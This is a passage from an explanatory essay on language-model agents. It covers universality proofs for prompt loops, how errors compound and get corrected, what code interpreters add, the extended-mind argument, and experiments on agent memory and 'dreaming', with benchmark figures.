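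A more serious problem is that universality requires very little. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that their loop is also universal with a *4-gram model*, a table that predicts the next word from the previous three, which nobody thinks is intelligent. In the 2023 construction, too, a table with 29 rows could have replaced the 540-billion-weight model. If the loop produces the same jump in computing power with a small table as with a language model, the jump can't be what makes the language model's system intelligent. Schuurmans and colleagues also conjecture that almost any language model is universal even before training, when its weights are random, though they call this extreme and have not proved it.

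Running a program is also different from finding the right one. In both proofs, people wrote the prompts and the model followed them. A cheap chip can run a program that proves a difficult theorem, but someone has to write that program first. Language models have the advantage that they can write programs themselves, and Schuurmans and colleagues argue that their main benefit over ordinary computers is that people can describe a problem to them without formalising it. But these abilities come from training, and the universality proofs don't depend on them. Similarly, Brösamle and Eckstein note that proving suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Transformers are hard to train even on some problems that a finite-state machine can solve.

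In terms of the automata hierarchy, the loop and the memory make the model a different kind of system. This changes what the system can compute, but not yet how intelligent it is. A model that already has useful skills can apply them to jobs much longer than its context window. How useful this is depends on how often it makes mistakes along the way.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, that is about 37%.

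Now suppose that the loop includes a check that finds and repairs a share $c$ of the errors. The probability becomes

$$\bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

If the check repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error, and a 100-step job succeeds about 90% of the time. A 1,000-step job with the check succeeds about as often as a 100-step job without it. Without the check, the 1,000-step job would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, and something would still have to identify the successful attempt.

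This is probably the loop's biggest practical contribution. It can take an agent from almost never finishing a long job to usually finishing it, even though no single step involves a new ability. To an outside observer, that could easily look like a change in kind.

Some jobs do require every step to succeed. In another of Lee's experiments, a small model read each rearrangement and an ordinary program kept track of the order. In one run, the model misread event 278 of 43,687, and the recorded order was then wrong at every later position. In other jobs, a later step can overwrite an earlier mistake.

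The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend, because errors cluster in the more difficult tasks. If half of all tasks have no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average error rate per step is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step tasks succeed instead of 37%. Clustering raises the overall success rate but makes retries less useful, since tasks that failed once are likely to fail again.

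Reliability can also fall as a job gets longer. When Lee's 27-billion-weight model wrote out its steps, it got the whole sequence right in 23 of 25 runs with 64 rearrangements, 6 of 8 with 128, and 1 of 4 with 256. If each step had stayed as reliable as in the 64-step runs, about 72% of the 256-step runs would have been correct. Four runs are far too few to be confident, but we would expect this decline if a long history makes each step harder.

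### Correction with and without outside feedback

The calculation also assumes that a check exists and that the model can use its result. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) distinguishes *intrinsic* feedback, which the model generates from its own knowledge, from *extrinsic* feedback, which comes from other sources such as tools or reference works.

The evidence on intrinsic feedback is mixed. A 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, cited in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found that models can fail to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites later studies in which self-correction lowered scores on harder benchmarks. But *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from both intrinsic and outside feedback, especially on multi-step problems, though the gains from outside feedback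 were steadier.

Checking could make things worse. Suppose a check on the same 100-step job repairs nine errors in ten but also turns one good step in 100 into a bad one. The error rate per step is then about 1.1%, and the job succeeds 33% of the time, compared with 37% without any check. When most steps are already right, even a small rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit. A model that checks its own work is also likely to miss some of its errors for the same reason it made them.

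Jiang and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the feedback is always complete and correct. They gave 19 models writing tasks with exact rules, such as a paragraph with a fixed number of words that includes certain phrases. There were three types of task, with 480 tasks of each type. After each draft, a program reported everything that was still wrong, including how many words to add or remove. The model could revise up to eight times.

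GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The average for all 19 models was 55.5%, and the lowest score was 17.4%, from a model with 1.7 billion weights. These figures include first drafts that were already correct, so they don't measure the benefit of the feedback alone. Size explained only part of the difference. Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights scored 75.8%, while a Qwen3 model with 32 billion scored 56.0%. When Jiang and colleagues gave the small Llama and three other small models the same first drafts, Llama's success rate was 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points higher than theirs. Acting on feedback therefore seems to be a separate skill, and the best current models have nearly mastered it on tasks like these.

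The failures show that revisions can be far from independent. Weaker models often got stuck, whereas eight independent revisions, each with a 50% chance of success, would all fail only 0.4% of the time. Depending on the type of task, between 79% and 90% of failed runs repeated an earlier draft word for word. For word-count tasks still unsolved after four revisions, Jiang and colleagues estimated that the odds of success in the remaining four were about 95% lower for a run made up entirely of repeats than for a run without any.

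They then tried deleting earlier drafts and feedback from the context window when a model got stuck, leaving only the current draft and the feedback on it. This made the small Llama model 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next revision, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 22%.

### Information or more computation

If a model only rereads its own text, the loop adds no information about the world, just as a person can't learn last night's football score by thinking longer. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory.

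More computation can still be very useful. The list of swaps already determines where Eve ends up, and the model needs the written steps only to work it out. A Sudoku's clues likewise determine its solution, and checking a completed grid is far easier than finding one. Self-checking should help most on problems like this, where a model can recognise a right answer more reliably than produce one.

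Feedback from outside the model doesn't always add information. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the word count follows entirely from the text the model has just written. The program only counted the words, which the model does badly. It was useful because it never miscounted, so it could not repeat the model's errors.

Other feedback does provide new information. Suppose the log-in bug from earlier happens because the company's server is set to the wrong time zone, and nothing in the code shows this. The agent couldn't find the cause by rereading the code, but it might find it from a failed log-in on the real server if the error message included the time. Running code and acting in the physical world can both provide such feedback.

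The budget test can help separate the two effects. If the model alone matches the full system when given more tokens, the loop mainly added computation. If it does so only once its context window contains the missing facts, the loop supplied information. A gap that remains after both changes suggests that the loop's checks caught errors the model could not find by itself.

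## What tools add

A *code interpreter* runs a program and returns whatever the program prints. It is useful to study because its output follows entirely from the program and data it receives, so any gain comes from computation rather than new information.

### A call to the interpreter

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) reproduces a competition problem about polygons whose corners all lie on a circle. A polygon has $m$ sides of length $a$ and $n$ sides of a different length $b$, and the circle's radius is $a+b$. The task is to count the pairs $(m, n)$, with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists.

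The model begins in ordinary text. Writing $x$ for $a/(a+b)$, it works out that the polygon exists if

$$m\arcsin\frac{x}{2} + n\arcsin\frac{1-x}{2} = \pi$$

for some $x$ between 0 and 1 other than one half, where the two lengths would be equal. It can't solve this equation by algebra, so it writes a short program that goes through all 10,000 pairs and tests whether the left side passes through $\pi$. The harness sees the marker that ends the code, runs the program and adds the printed result, 940, to the context window. The model then continues from there and gives 940 as its answer.

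If the program crashes, the harness returns the error message instead. In *PRUNETIR*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) counted failed calls by Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Attempts that ended in a wrong answer contained 14.6 failed calls on average, compared with 2.0 in successful attempts. Hard problems probably cause both failed calls and wrong answers. But the model's success rate rose from 62.1% to 72.7% when the harness deleted failed calls from the context, restarted from an earlier point if the model was stuck, and eventually told it to carry on without the tool.

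### A theorem about what a model can produce

Lin and Xu want to show that a tool gives a model abilities it did not have before. They start from the model's *support*, the set of all outputs that it produces with a probability above zero. That set is too generous to be informative, because a model may give a very long and lucky guess some tiny probability. They therefore add a threshold, $\varepsilon$, and define the *empirical support* as

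$$\mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(p) = \{\,y : p(y \mid x) \ge \varepsilon\,\},$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y$ is a complete output, including the reasoning. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the set contains only outputs that the model would write at least once in 1,000 attempts on average.

The theorem states that, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of the text-only model is strictly smaller than that of the same model with a tool:

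$$\mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(q_{\text{text}}) \subset \mathrm{supp}_\varepsilon(p_{\text{tool}}).$$

Lin and Xu first note that a model with a tool can still write anything the text-only model can, by never calling the tool. To construct an output that only the tool makes likely, they imagine a *random oracle*, which returns a random string of $m$ bits for each new question and the same string whenever that question is repeated. The model with the tool can query the oracle, while the text-only model has to guess the string and is right with probability $2^{-m}$, or about one in a million for 20 bits. Any threshold between the two models' probabilities of producing the correct string separates the two sets.

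This assumes that both sides use the same model, that the model with the tool has a reasonable chance of making the right call, and that nobody can predict what the tool will return. The proof depends almost entirely on the last assumption. The random oracle is a more extreme case of last night's football score, which a model can look up but not work out. A Python interpreter is different, because given enough steps a model could trace the polygon program itself and reach 940. The proof therefore doesn't show that the model needed the interpreter to get this answer.

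The easier half of the proof also has a gap. A model that ignores its tool could give every old output *some* probability, but the theorem requires a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, and real models behave differently when they have a tool. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, gave three models a calculator and school word problems, most of them padded with plausible but irrelevant sentences. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% by reasoning in text and 76.6% with the calculator, while Qwen3-4B fell from 85.4% to 52.1%. GPT-4.1-mini did just as badly with the calculator on the original, unpadded problems, so the padding wasn't the main cause.

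To find the source of the loss, they replaced the calculator with a dummy that returned nothing useful. GPT-4.1-mini's score dropped to 48.8%. Restoring the real calculator recovered 27.8 points, but the model still scored below plain reasoning. The dummy test probably overstates how much the calling format itself lowers the score, because a model that relies on a broken calculator will do badly. The overall deficit is still real, although it was much smaller, between 0.6 and 2.5 points, on questions that require combining facts from several passages. None of these models was at the frontier in 2026, and they could already solve most of the word problems without help.

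### Ten million checks in three lines

Lin and Xu's argument from *token efficiency* is more persuasive. Suppose we want to know how many whole numbers up to ten million are divisible by the sum of their own digits. (18 is one, because 1 + 8 = 9.) A model with an interpreter can write:

```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 10_000_001): count += n % sum(map(int, str(n))) == 0
print(count)
```

This takes roughly 50 tokens, and searching ten times as far would add one digit. Without the interpreter, the model has to write out every check. At 30 tokens per check, about what Claude Sonnet 5.5 used per room swap in Lee's experiment, the whole list would take 300 million tokens. Lin and Xu limited responses to 16,384 tokens, which is enough for about 550 numbers. Even if the model made only one mistake in a million checks, it would finish the list without a mistake about once in 22,000 attempts.

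To generalize this, they treat all outputs that carry out the same algorithm as one *strategy*, and call a strategy *feasible* if the model can carry it out within a given number of tokens. They argue that for any such limit, some problems are large enough that the strategy is feasible only with the tool, because the written-out version gets longer as the problem grows, while the program stays about the same length.

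This result limits the strategies a text-only model can use, but the model doesn't need the loop if it finds a shortcut to the answer. For example, adding up all the numbers to ten million would also be hopeless one step at a time, but a school formula gives the total in a single line. The theorem also fixes the budget before the problem is chosen, so a large enough budget would make any particular problem solvable. This argument alone therefore doesn't show that the interpreter passes the budget test.

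But I suspect few users care about the distinction when a laptop finishes the loop in seconds and a model writing 100 tokens per second would need about five weeks.

### Scores with and without the interpreter

For their experiments, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with Python available. They then compared it with the ordinary Qwen3-8B working in text. The test problems came from two years of the AIME, with 30 problems each, and from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems from which they took 512 of the hardest. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one attempt was correct:

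| Attempts | AIME 2024: Python | AIME 2024: text | AIME 2025: Python | AIME 2025: text | Omni-MATH: Python | Omni-MATH: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | 63.3 | 68.4 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| 8 | 88.3 | 80.5 | 87.9 | 72.6 | 68.7 | 51.5 |
| 256 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 86.7 | 82.0 | 68.4 |

On Omni-MATH, the model with Python solved 15.4% of the problems that the text model never solved in 256 attempts, and failed on 1.8% that the text model did solve. Lin and Xu conclude that the tool breaks the "capability ceiling" of text-only models.

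However, the text model was still improving when the experiment stopped, so the figures don't show a ceiling. Its last three doublings, from 32 attempts to 256, added 3.3, 3.0 and 2.6 points on Omni-MATH. Eight attempts with Python scored about as well as 256 without it, which is a large gain in efficiency, but Python may not account for all of it because only the model with Python had received the extra training.

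The gain also appeared on problems that don't need much calculation. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each Omni-MATH problem from 1 (abstract) to 5 (solvable with a textbook algorithm). The lead was largest at the top of the scale, but with 256 attempts it was still about nine points for problems rated 2.5 or lower. In one example, the model guessed from a simple case that the answer was $\sqrt{3}$, used Python to check the guess on a few other cases, and then went back to algebra for a proof. The program did little of the mathematics, but it let the model test an idea easily before committing to it. All the problems had answers that a program could grade, so the result may not extend to problems that ask only for a proof.

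Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, ran a cleaner comparison by testing the same models with and without code execution. Their puzzle is based on a hidden logical formula with many terms, each depending on three out of 12 bits. The prompt gives the model all the information it needs, which is the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output. The model has to cancel the effect of the known terms in each example, then work out which three bits explain what remains.

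With 15 known terms and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all ten puzzles and Claude Opus 4.8 solved six. With 127 known terms, each solved three of 100 without tools, but when they could run code, Sol solved all 50 and Opus solved 49 of 50. With 255 known terms and no code, Sol solved one of 100 and Opus solved none, about what guessing would give. With code, Sol solved 44 of the 46 puzzles it completed and Opus solved 49 of 50.

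Koplow and colleagues also tested whether writing a program helps by organising the model's thinking. They let two smaller models solve a puzzle with code, then turned off code execution for the next step but left the correct program and its output in the context window. Neither model got more than 0.4% right, even with three chances to revise, so having the program in context didn't help unless it could be run.

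These results come closer to passing the budget test than Lin and Xu's, but the calculation isn't enormous. With 127 known terms, about half of them active in any example, it takes roughly 2,000 small evaluations, which a model could write out in tens of thousands of tokens. At one error per 1,000 evaluations, though, the model would complete them all correctly only 13% of the time. The interpreter's advantage here is probably reliability, and newer models may need the interpreter's help less. In Lee's tests, three newer models tracked 1,000 room swaps without tools.

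### Whose intelligence is it?

A sceptic could reply that the intelligence in these examples belongs to Python or to the people who built it. Most people wouldn't say a student had become better at arithmetic because the school now allowed calculators.

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known argument for counting the calculator as part of the mind. Its example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape through 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. If an implant in the brain did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking. By Clark and Chalmers's *parity principle*, being outside the skull is not in itself a reason to treat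 the button differently.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to memory with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

One objection is that a person can lose a notebook, whereas real mental abilities go wherever the person does. Clark and Chalmers accept that portability matters, but only because it makes a resource reliable. In their view, a calculator that is always there when its owner needs it is part of the owner's basic equipment. A critic can still reject the parity principle because it assumes that location makes no difference.

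The two views lead to different tests. If we want to know about the model, we should take the tool away, or give several models the same tool and compare them. Koplow and colleagues compared two versions of a small, four-billion-weight model with the same access to code. The version trained for extended reasoning stayed accurate on long puzzles, while the version without that training got worse as the puzzles grew, so the interpreter alone can't explain the success. If we want to know about the whole system, we should test it with the tools it will actually have, because a score obtained with an interpreter is weak evidence of how a product without one will perform.

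A system can improve while the model's own contribution gets worse. *From Proof to Program* (2025) reports that tools raised final accuracy by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that models relied too heavily on the tools' output and gave shallower mathematical reasoning.

Asking which part of the system did the difficult step is more informative than asking who made the tool, because people also made the model and wrote most of what it learned from. In the polygon problem, the model found the equation and a way to test it, and the interpreter did 10,000 routine checks. If a model sends a chess position to a chess program and copies out the reply, the chess program has done the difficult step.

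Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, a language model with tools isn't necessarily a new kind of intelligence. On their account, people have long extended their minds with language, paper and slide rules, and a model with an interpreter would be another extended mind.

### Moving the tool into the weights

Training can also move the boundary between model and tool by teaching the model some of what the tool used to provide. In the simplest case, the model learns only the tool's documentation. *TInR* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each tool its own token and trained a model to recall the tool's documentation from that token. The model no longer needs the instructions in its context window, but the tool still runs outside the model. On a benchmark outside the training data, the model produced fully correct tool calls 26.0% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier method.

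Other researchers try to teach the model to do what the tool does. Much of this work is on models that use tools to enlarge part of an image, read its text or extract numbers from a chart. These tools may add less than they seem to. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) found that access to tools did not consistently enlarge the set of problems that two such systems could solve, and that many tool calls only confirmed an answer or helped with problems the model could solve anyway.

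Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, asked which benefits of tools a model can learn to get without them. They took questions a seven-billion-parameter model got wrong alone but right with a tool, and ran the tool again on the reduced image the model actually receives. If the tool still worked, the model's input already contained the evidence and the tool had only done computation on it. If it failed, the tool had been using detail the model never saw.

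They then compared two models trained on the same data, one with tools and one without, and tested both with no tools. Of the questions where the input contained the evidence, the share that only the tool-trained model solved peaked at about 19% and later fell to 14%. Where the evidence was missing, the share stayed near 2%, which was no more than noise. Given a sharper image, the model learned to answer those questions without tools almost as easily as the others.

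Cui and colleagues next trained the model specifically for absorption. They gradually withdrew the tools and required the model to write what each tool would have returned, rewarding it when its version was close to the real output. The 14% rose to 42%. Without tools, the model averaged 74.3 across three groups of benchmarks, compared with 70.8 after ordinary training. It also kept its lead over the original model when both had 256 attempts, which suggests that it had learned something new rather than just using old abilities more often. Some models that still used tools did better at reading text and finding small details.

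Learning to work without a tool can interfere with using it. *SpatialCLI* (2026) describes a model trained only to work without its spatial tools. When it was given the tools again, it used them on 40% of the problems, but made about 51 calls on each of those. Training it to work both with and without the tools reduced the average to 1.3 calls across all problems.

If training can absorb a tool's whole advantage, the tool was supplying a skill that the model could have had by itself. Whether researchers attribute the gain to the system or to the model then depends on whether they test before or after that training. Chart reading seems to be partly such a skill, and the careful bookkeeping in Koplow and colleagues' puzzles might be too. Training can't replace a tool that looks up last night's football score, because the weights can only store facts that existed when training ended. It also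 can't fully replace a tool that runs ten million checks, unless there is a shortcut for the model to learn. Without one, the model might learn to make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to write out every check.

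## Whether agents learn from stored memory

What an agent learns during a task disappears with the context window unless the harness stores it elsewhere. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports experiments on such storage with Claude models. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, Anthropic counts as memory only what Claude learns from experience and keeps between sessions. That excludes changes to the weights, in-context learning within a session, and compaction.

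An agent can easily keep information, but to pass the learning test it must also outperform the same agent with an empty memory. Its lead must grow and extend to unfamiliar tasks.

### The life of a memory

Imagine that a programmer mentions to an agent that the company's log-in server runs on Tokyo time. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a commercial service that would handle this remark in five steps:

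1. *Extraction.* A model reads the conversation and writes the fact down as a separate item.
2. *Classification.* It labels the item as a fact, an event, an instruction or a short-lived task, and adds a topic, keywords and some searches that might later need it.
3. *Deduplication.* The service compares the item with those already in the store. A new fact on the same topic replaces the old one in search results, though the old version stays on file.
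4. *Storage.* The service indexes the words and also turns the item into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings.
5. *Recall.* Weeks later, the agent asks why some log-ins fail. The service searches the keywords, topics, vectors and original conversations, ranks what it finds, and has a model write an answer from the best results.

If the server later moves to London time, the new fact should replace the old one, but this happens only if the model gives both facts the same topic. If it files one under "log-in server" and the other under "time zones", both stay marked as current and the agent may retrieve either.

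Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a simpler design, in which Claude creates, reads, updates and deletes ordinary files in a folder. On Anthropic's internal search tasks, combining the folder with a feature that clears old tool results from the context window raised performance by 39%. Clearing old results alone raised it by 29%, so the folder added only about 8% on top of that.

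Revising and deleting notes matter as much as writing them. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only added notes then scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory, which had no outdated notes to rely on.

### Dreaming as an algorithm

Some harnesses revise an agent's notes between sessions, a process that developers call *dreaming*. In Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the company introduced it as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns and tidies the notes. As the newsletter kenhuangus summarises Anthropic's documentation, one dream takes a memory store $M$ and the transcripts $T_1, \dots, T_k$ of up to 100 sessions, and produces a new store:

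$$M' = D(M, T_1, \dots, T_k), \qquad 1 \le k \le 100.$$

$D$ is a language model that works through the files. It merges duplicate notes, replaces those that are out of date or contradicted, and adds new insights. It leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer can discard a bad result. The model's weights don't change either. The name "dreaming" comes from a comparison with sleep, when the brain replays recent experiences and seems to turn some of them into lasting knowledge, but the algorithm doesn't depend on that comparison.

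During a session, Claude has to guess which details will matter later, but dreaming happens afterwards and can use the transcript of what happened.

Anthropic's clearest example comes from the video game Pokémon Red. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road that led to the mountain. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but wrongly wrote in its notes that the building was east of the mountain. So when Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed. It fell off the ledge three times, walked back to the previous town for supplies, and never reached the next city.

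Anthropic then ran a dream on the same notes, in which Claude compared them with the transcript and found and corrected the mistake. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that, starting from the corrected notes, Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

This is one example with one run on each side, and it was favourable because the transcript contained the evidence needed to correct the note. A dream can also introduce errors. If each dream garbled 2% of the notes that were still correct, only about 36% would be intact after 50 dreams. A later dream can repair this damage only if the harness has kept the original transcripts, rather than just the previous dream's summary.

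### An experiment that isolates the gain

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent gains from its own experience. Each task is a long series of problems that share a hidden structure. The agent should be able to learn this structure from feedback on the early problems, but not from general training. Two or three specialists in each field checked that the task was realistic and that there was something to learn.

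The last column of this table describes how much experience helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the best overall result, when it kept its full history:

| Domain | Hidden structure | Effect of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Layout of the codebase | Minimal |
| Radio monitoring | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Large, building up steadily |
| Disease outbreaks | How the outbreaks develop | Minimal |
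| Databases | Naming and formatting conventions | Mostly fewer complete failures |
| Poker | Opponents' strategies | Minimal |
| Sales forecasting | Patterns in demand | Large from the third problem onwards |

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about Amazon product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. For each question, the agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries, and its reward is the share of those 15 that it doesn't use. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

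Asawa and colleagues run every system twice on each problem $t$, once with its accumulated experience and once without. The difference between the two rewards is the *gain*:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{with}} - r_t^{\text{without}}.$$

If an agent needs three queries with its experience and nine without, its rewards are 0.8 and 0.4 and its gain is 0.4. To compare different tasks, they divide the average gain by the largest gain the system could have made:

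$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{with}} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{without}}}.$$

In this example, the agent closed 0.4 of a possible 0.6, so its normalised gain is 67%.

The simplest system kept the whole conversation in the context window, which is plain in-context learning. A second system had the model keep a notepad, and the harness inserted the notes at the next step. Mem0 extracted memories automatically and retrieved the ten most relevant, while ACE maintained a playbook that it updated after every problem. Asawa and colleagues also tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which compact their conversations. The average normalised gains across the six domains, in percent, were:

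| Model | Full history | Notepad | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 18.2 | Claude Code 23.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 7.8 | Mem0 20.2, Codex 14.6, ACE 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 9.4 | not tested |

The best system closed only a quarter of the gap between its score without experience and the maximum score. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. With the same model, ACE gained less than half as much as using the full history did, and it cost more than three times as much, at $62.80 per run.

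But these results don't support such a broad conclusion. Mem0 matched full history with GPT-5.4 at almost the same cost, and the notepad did slightly better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the difference is within the margin of error. The strongest evidence against notes is that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did clearly worse with notepads than with their full histories.

Full history preserves details that seemed unimportant when the agent first saw them, which notes can leave out. The benchmark can compare notes with near-complete recall because each series has only tens of problems. After a year on one company's software, an agent's whole history wouldn't fit into a context window, so the agent would have to select what to keep.

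An agent can also improve without learning a general rule. In the radio task, the agent receives 90 scans and has to report every channel in use, including those currently silent. Once it has seen a transmitter at 395 MHz, it only has to keep that transmitter on its list. This memory is useful but closer to recall than to the open-ended learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka had in mind.

### How newer models use the same folder

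Asawa and colleagues tested models from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic later ran the database task with newer models. Each question began a new session, and Claude could see nothing from earlier sessions except a memory folder. After each attempt, Claude received the correct answer and could write a note.

According to 机器之心, those notes differed greatly between models. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 usually recorded a rule along with the evidence for it, and added warnings about mistakes.

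박정환's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, gives some of the scores. With the folder, Opus 5.5 rose from 0.655 to 0.838 and Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. Opus 5 started lower, at 0.564, and reached about 0.82. If 1 is the highest possible score, Opus 5.5 closed 53% of the gap between its starting score and a perfect one. In the earlier tests of this domain, Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code closed 43.6%. The harnesses differ, so the newer model may not account for all of the improvement.

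Gain is hard to interpret on its own because the better a model does without notes, the less it can gain from them, and a model that was already perfect without them would gain nothing. Opus 5 gained about 0.26 from its memory and Opus 5.5 only 0.18, but they ended at nearly the same level because Opus 5.5 did better without notes.

Agents sometimes seem to learn poorly because they don't read their notes. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten without a reminder. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and to test its guesses about why it had gone wrong, its score almost doubled. Because the prompt changed both habits, reading may not account for the whole improvement. More detailed guidance could also do harm, as when an instruction to record only failures removed most of the benefit of memory for both Opus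 4.7 and Opus 5.

This is one company's study of its own models in one of the benchmark's six domains, and the other domains may be harder. In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam*, a benchmark of office-style work in which an agent has to pass each level to unlock the next, still described continual learning as a key challenge for current harnesses. It gives no reason to think that the newest models have solved the problem.

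### Four hundred files and one badge

Anthropic's best-known comparison also comes from Pokémon Red, where badges measure a player's progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge and written 413 files of notes, totaling nearly a million characters. Claude Fable 5 had won four badges and written ten files, totaling about 43,000 characters.

Sonnet 3.7 opened a separate file for almost every battle, item and character, and these notes soon went out of date because the game kept changing. At one point, it began its fourth main memory folder, then spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without moving in the game. Fable 5 mostly left out of its notes what it could read off the screen, such as its money or position, and wrote down plans, routes and rules it had tested. For instance, after seven failed attempts to catch an easy Pokémon, it recorded a change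 in button timing that had worked.

The comparison doesn't show that shorter notes won the three extra badges, because the model changed too. Fable 5 is more than a year newer, and would probably read the screen better, plan further ahead and win more badges even without notes. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, also points out that Anthropic reported only one game per model, so luck could account for some of the difference. The 17 wasted steps are direct evidence that bad notes can waste time, but they don't show how many badges were missed as a result.

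Two further runs, in which Fable 5 and Sonnet 3.7 start with each other's folders, would help show how much the notes matter. If each model got about as far as the other had with that folder, the notes would be the main cause. If Fable 5 won four badges with either folder, the notes would hardly matter. A mixed result is more likely, because a better model may also benefit more from the same memory. The blog monkfrom.earth quotes Anthropic's finding that a file memory improved Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

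Another experiment keeps the agent the same and changes only its memory. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* describes an agent that never sees its own conversation. For each decision, the harness builds a new prompt from slots for instructions, currently legal actions, game rules, summaries of earlier games and tactical skills. The agent won three of ten games without the memory slots and six with the library of tactical skills.

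With only ten games per version, the agent with the library would get at least six of the nine wins by chance about 18% of the time, even if the library made no difference. The agent also did equally well whether people wrote the skills by hand or software generated them from templates, so the six wins are evidence that good advice helps, but not that the agent learned it. The evidence for learning is that agents that kept updating their memory between games reached difficulty levels six to eight, while those that didn't reached only levels two to four.

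### Turning documents into a wiki

Anthropic also used dreaming to build a wiki, a set of linked pages on different subjects, from about 350,000 internal files belonging to Stainless, a software company it had bought. The files contained roughly 420 million tokens. Over a series of sessions, Opus 5 agents explored the files, wrote the pages, merged duplicates, and checked statements against the files, coordinating through a shared log. Claude then had to answer 25 questions about the company.

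With only the wiki to consult, Claude met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128. It did slightly better, at 53%, with ordinary search of the original files and no wiki. With both, it met 61% and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question.

The saving does not include the tokens used to build the wiki. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, the wiki would have to answer about 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as it took to build. That might be reasonable for a company whose employees consult it every day, but not for someone with 25 questions.

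The wiki helped more when the answer was spread across several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, many of which needed judgement or arithmetic, Claude scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search. On another legal task, where a single file usually contained the answer, the wiki gave no clear benefit. In one case, Claude reorganised ten documents into 68 pages that were together 1.77 times as long as the originals.

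These results show that agents can do some of the work of answering later questions in advance. It is less clear whether this is learning from experience, because the files already contained the information and Claude could have found it by rereading them. Under the budget test, much of the wiki's advantage may come from computation that the harness did earlier and saved.

### Storing, retrieving and transferring a rule

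An agent can fail to learn from a rule in three ways. It may store a wrong rule, fail to find a correct one when it is needed, or find it and not see how it applies to a new problem. Suppose an agent fixes the log-in bug and writes a note to check whether the server and the user are in different time zones. A month later, a calendar in another program shows meetings on the wrong day. The note would help, but a search for "calendar" might not find it, and even if the agent found it, it would have to recognise that a log-in error and a wrong date can have the same cause.

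We can tell these failures apart by putting the correct rule in the agent's context window. If the agent then solves the calendar problem, it can transfer the rule, and the problem was in storage or retrieval. A better search system won't help if the agent still fails.

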